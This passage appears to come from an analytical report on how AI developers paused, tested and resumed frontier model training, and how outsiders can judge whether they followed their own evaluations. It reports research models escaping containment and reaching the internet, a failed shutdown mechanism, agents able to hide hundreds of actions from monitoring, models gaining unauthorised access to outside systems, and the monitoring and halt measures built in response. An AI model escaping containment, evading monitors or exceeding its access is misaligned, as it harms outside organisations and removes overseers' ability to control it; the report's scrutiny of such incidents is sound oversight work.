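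| What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | What OpenAI did, or required, before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of its leading models with code or internet tools, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Built a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each project separately |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks | The attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical cyber threshold | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems; widened monitoring |
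| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | The same | Smaller runs to study behaviour and test safeguards; "more evidence of alignment" |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | Had AI agents try to break out; fixed the flaws they found; improved monitoring and shutdown |

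The first three rows come from OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These were delays rather than departures, and some had clearer conditions for ending than others. A research project involving Astra could restart once staff had moved it to an environment that met the new security standard, which someone inside the company could verify. OpenAI did not say what would count as enough evidence of alignment for the largest run, or set a date for deciding, so an outsider could not tell whether it later met that condition or relaxed it.

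The new monitoring rules were more precise. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all the training in which models used tools. Under the August rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it processes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Requiring staff to justify continuing is a better default than requiring them to justify a pause. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

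Some safety experts thought OpenAI should have stopped earlier. Its framework requires a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical level, for example by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached that level. Astra was not one of those models, and OpenAI did not decide that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. If the experts were right, OpenAI failed to make an evaluation in time rather than overriding one.

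OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay ended in a staged roll-out. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's evaluators opposed it.

Less than three weeks later, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers computers can use, and that OpenAI's shutdown mechanism had failed. So the August work had been incomplete, as OpenAI had said at the time.

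During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and used these to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

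It was a good test because it could have failed, and in some respects did. But OpenAI designed it, ran it and judged the result. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

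On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI resumed training three days later. If it published its documentation for that decision, outsiders could check whether it had met its own proposal.

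Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic thought its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right, since a company with good containment gains less from pausing, but it was judging its own safeguards, as OpenAI was when it resumed.

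### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

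Neither company has released these models to the public, so there is no departure to classify yet. A general fear among staff is also not an evaluation of a particular model. "Many" employees could be a small share of a large workforce, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

Researchers have also voiced this fear publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), another researcher said publicly that more senior employees worry more, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. These people know the models well, so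 their warnings are a good reason to ask what the evaluators advised if either company releases one.

Making a model available to staff is also a release decision, but to a smaller group. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming, AI agent tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The lack of a public release is therefore not evidence that Anthropic thought Model 2 too dangerous. Nor does it show that the company has avoided the risks, since a model that staff use for programming may have access to the company's own systems.

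### What outsiders can and cannot tell

| Case | Classification | How the public found out | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Probably no departure | Anthropic's system card, on the day of release | Whether Apollo would have accepted the final version |
| GPT-4o update | Override of an informal internal warning | OpenAI's explanation, a week after the release | What reasons OpenAI recorded before the release |
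| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No departure shown; late documents | Critics noticed that the card was missing | What Google's evaluators recommended |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No departure shown; disputed rule | A watchdog compared the release with OpenAI's framework | Why the advisory group thought the evidence on autonomy was enough |
| August and September pauses | Delay | OpenAI's statements | Whether an independent evaluator would have let work resume |
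| GPT-6.1 Astra | No departure | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI | How far the model fell short |

These cases cannot show how often developers depart from evaluations, because nobody knows how many evaluations they commissioned, how many advised against a release, or how many times a company went ahead anyway. Counting the known cases would also make the most open companies look worst. For example, the count would include a warning that Anthropic chose to publish against one of its models, but would miss the same warning if a rival had kept it private.

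Companies have been slow to disclose even events that outsiders could detect. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and others often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. A hacked company has its own logs, but when an executive ignores a tester's advice, the only evidence may be an email inside the developer, so more of these cases probably stay hidden.

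A developer can also avoid unwelcome findings by giving its testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed the story, including one tester's view that the change was reckless. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, citing its automated tests and its testing of nearly finished models. Automation may well have saved months of work, but rushed testers, like the understaffed ones at the Pentagon, may miss faults they would otherwise have reported.

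The California lawsuit may add more to the record than any voluntary disclosure so far. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether staff saw the signs and overrode a warning, or whether the monitoring failed and nobody saw them.

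No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the state could read what OpenAI's staff wrote before the attack, just as GAO's auditors read the engine studies.

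Outside evaluators may provide some evidence sooner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under the agreements OpenAI signed in November, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If METR reports before OpenAI decides whether to release the resulting model, and publishes a clear recommendation, readers will be able to compare that recommendation with OpenAI's decision.
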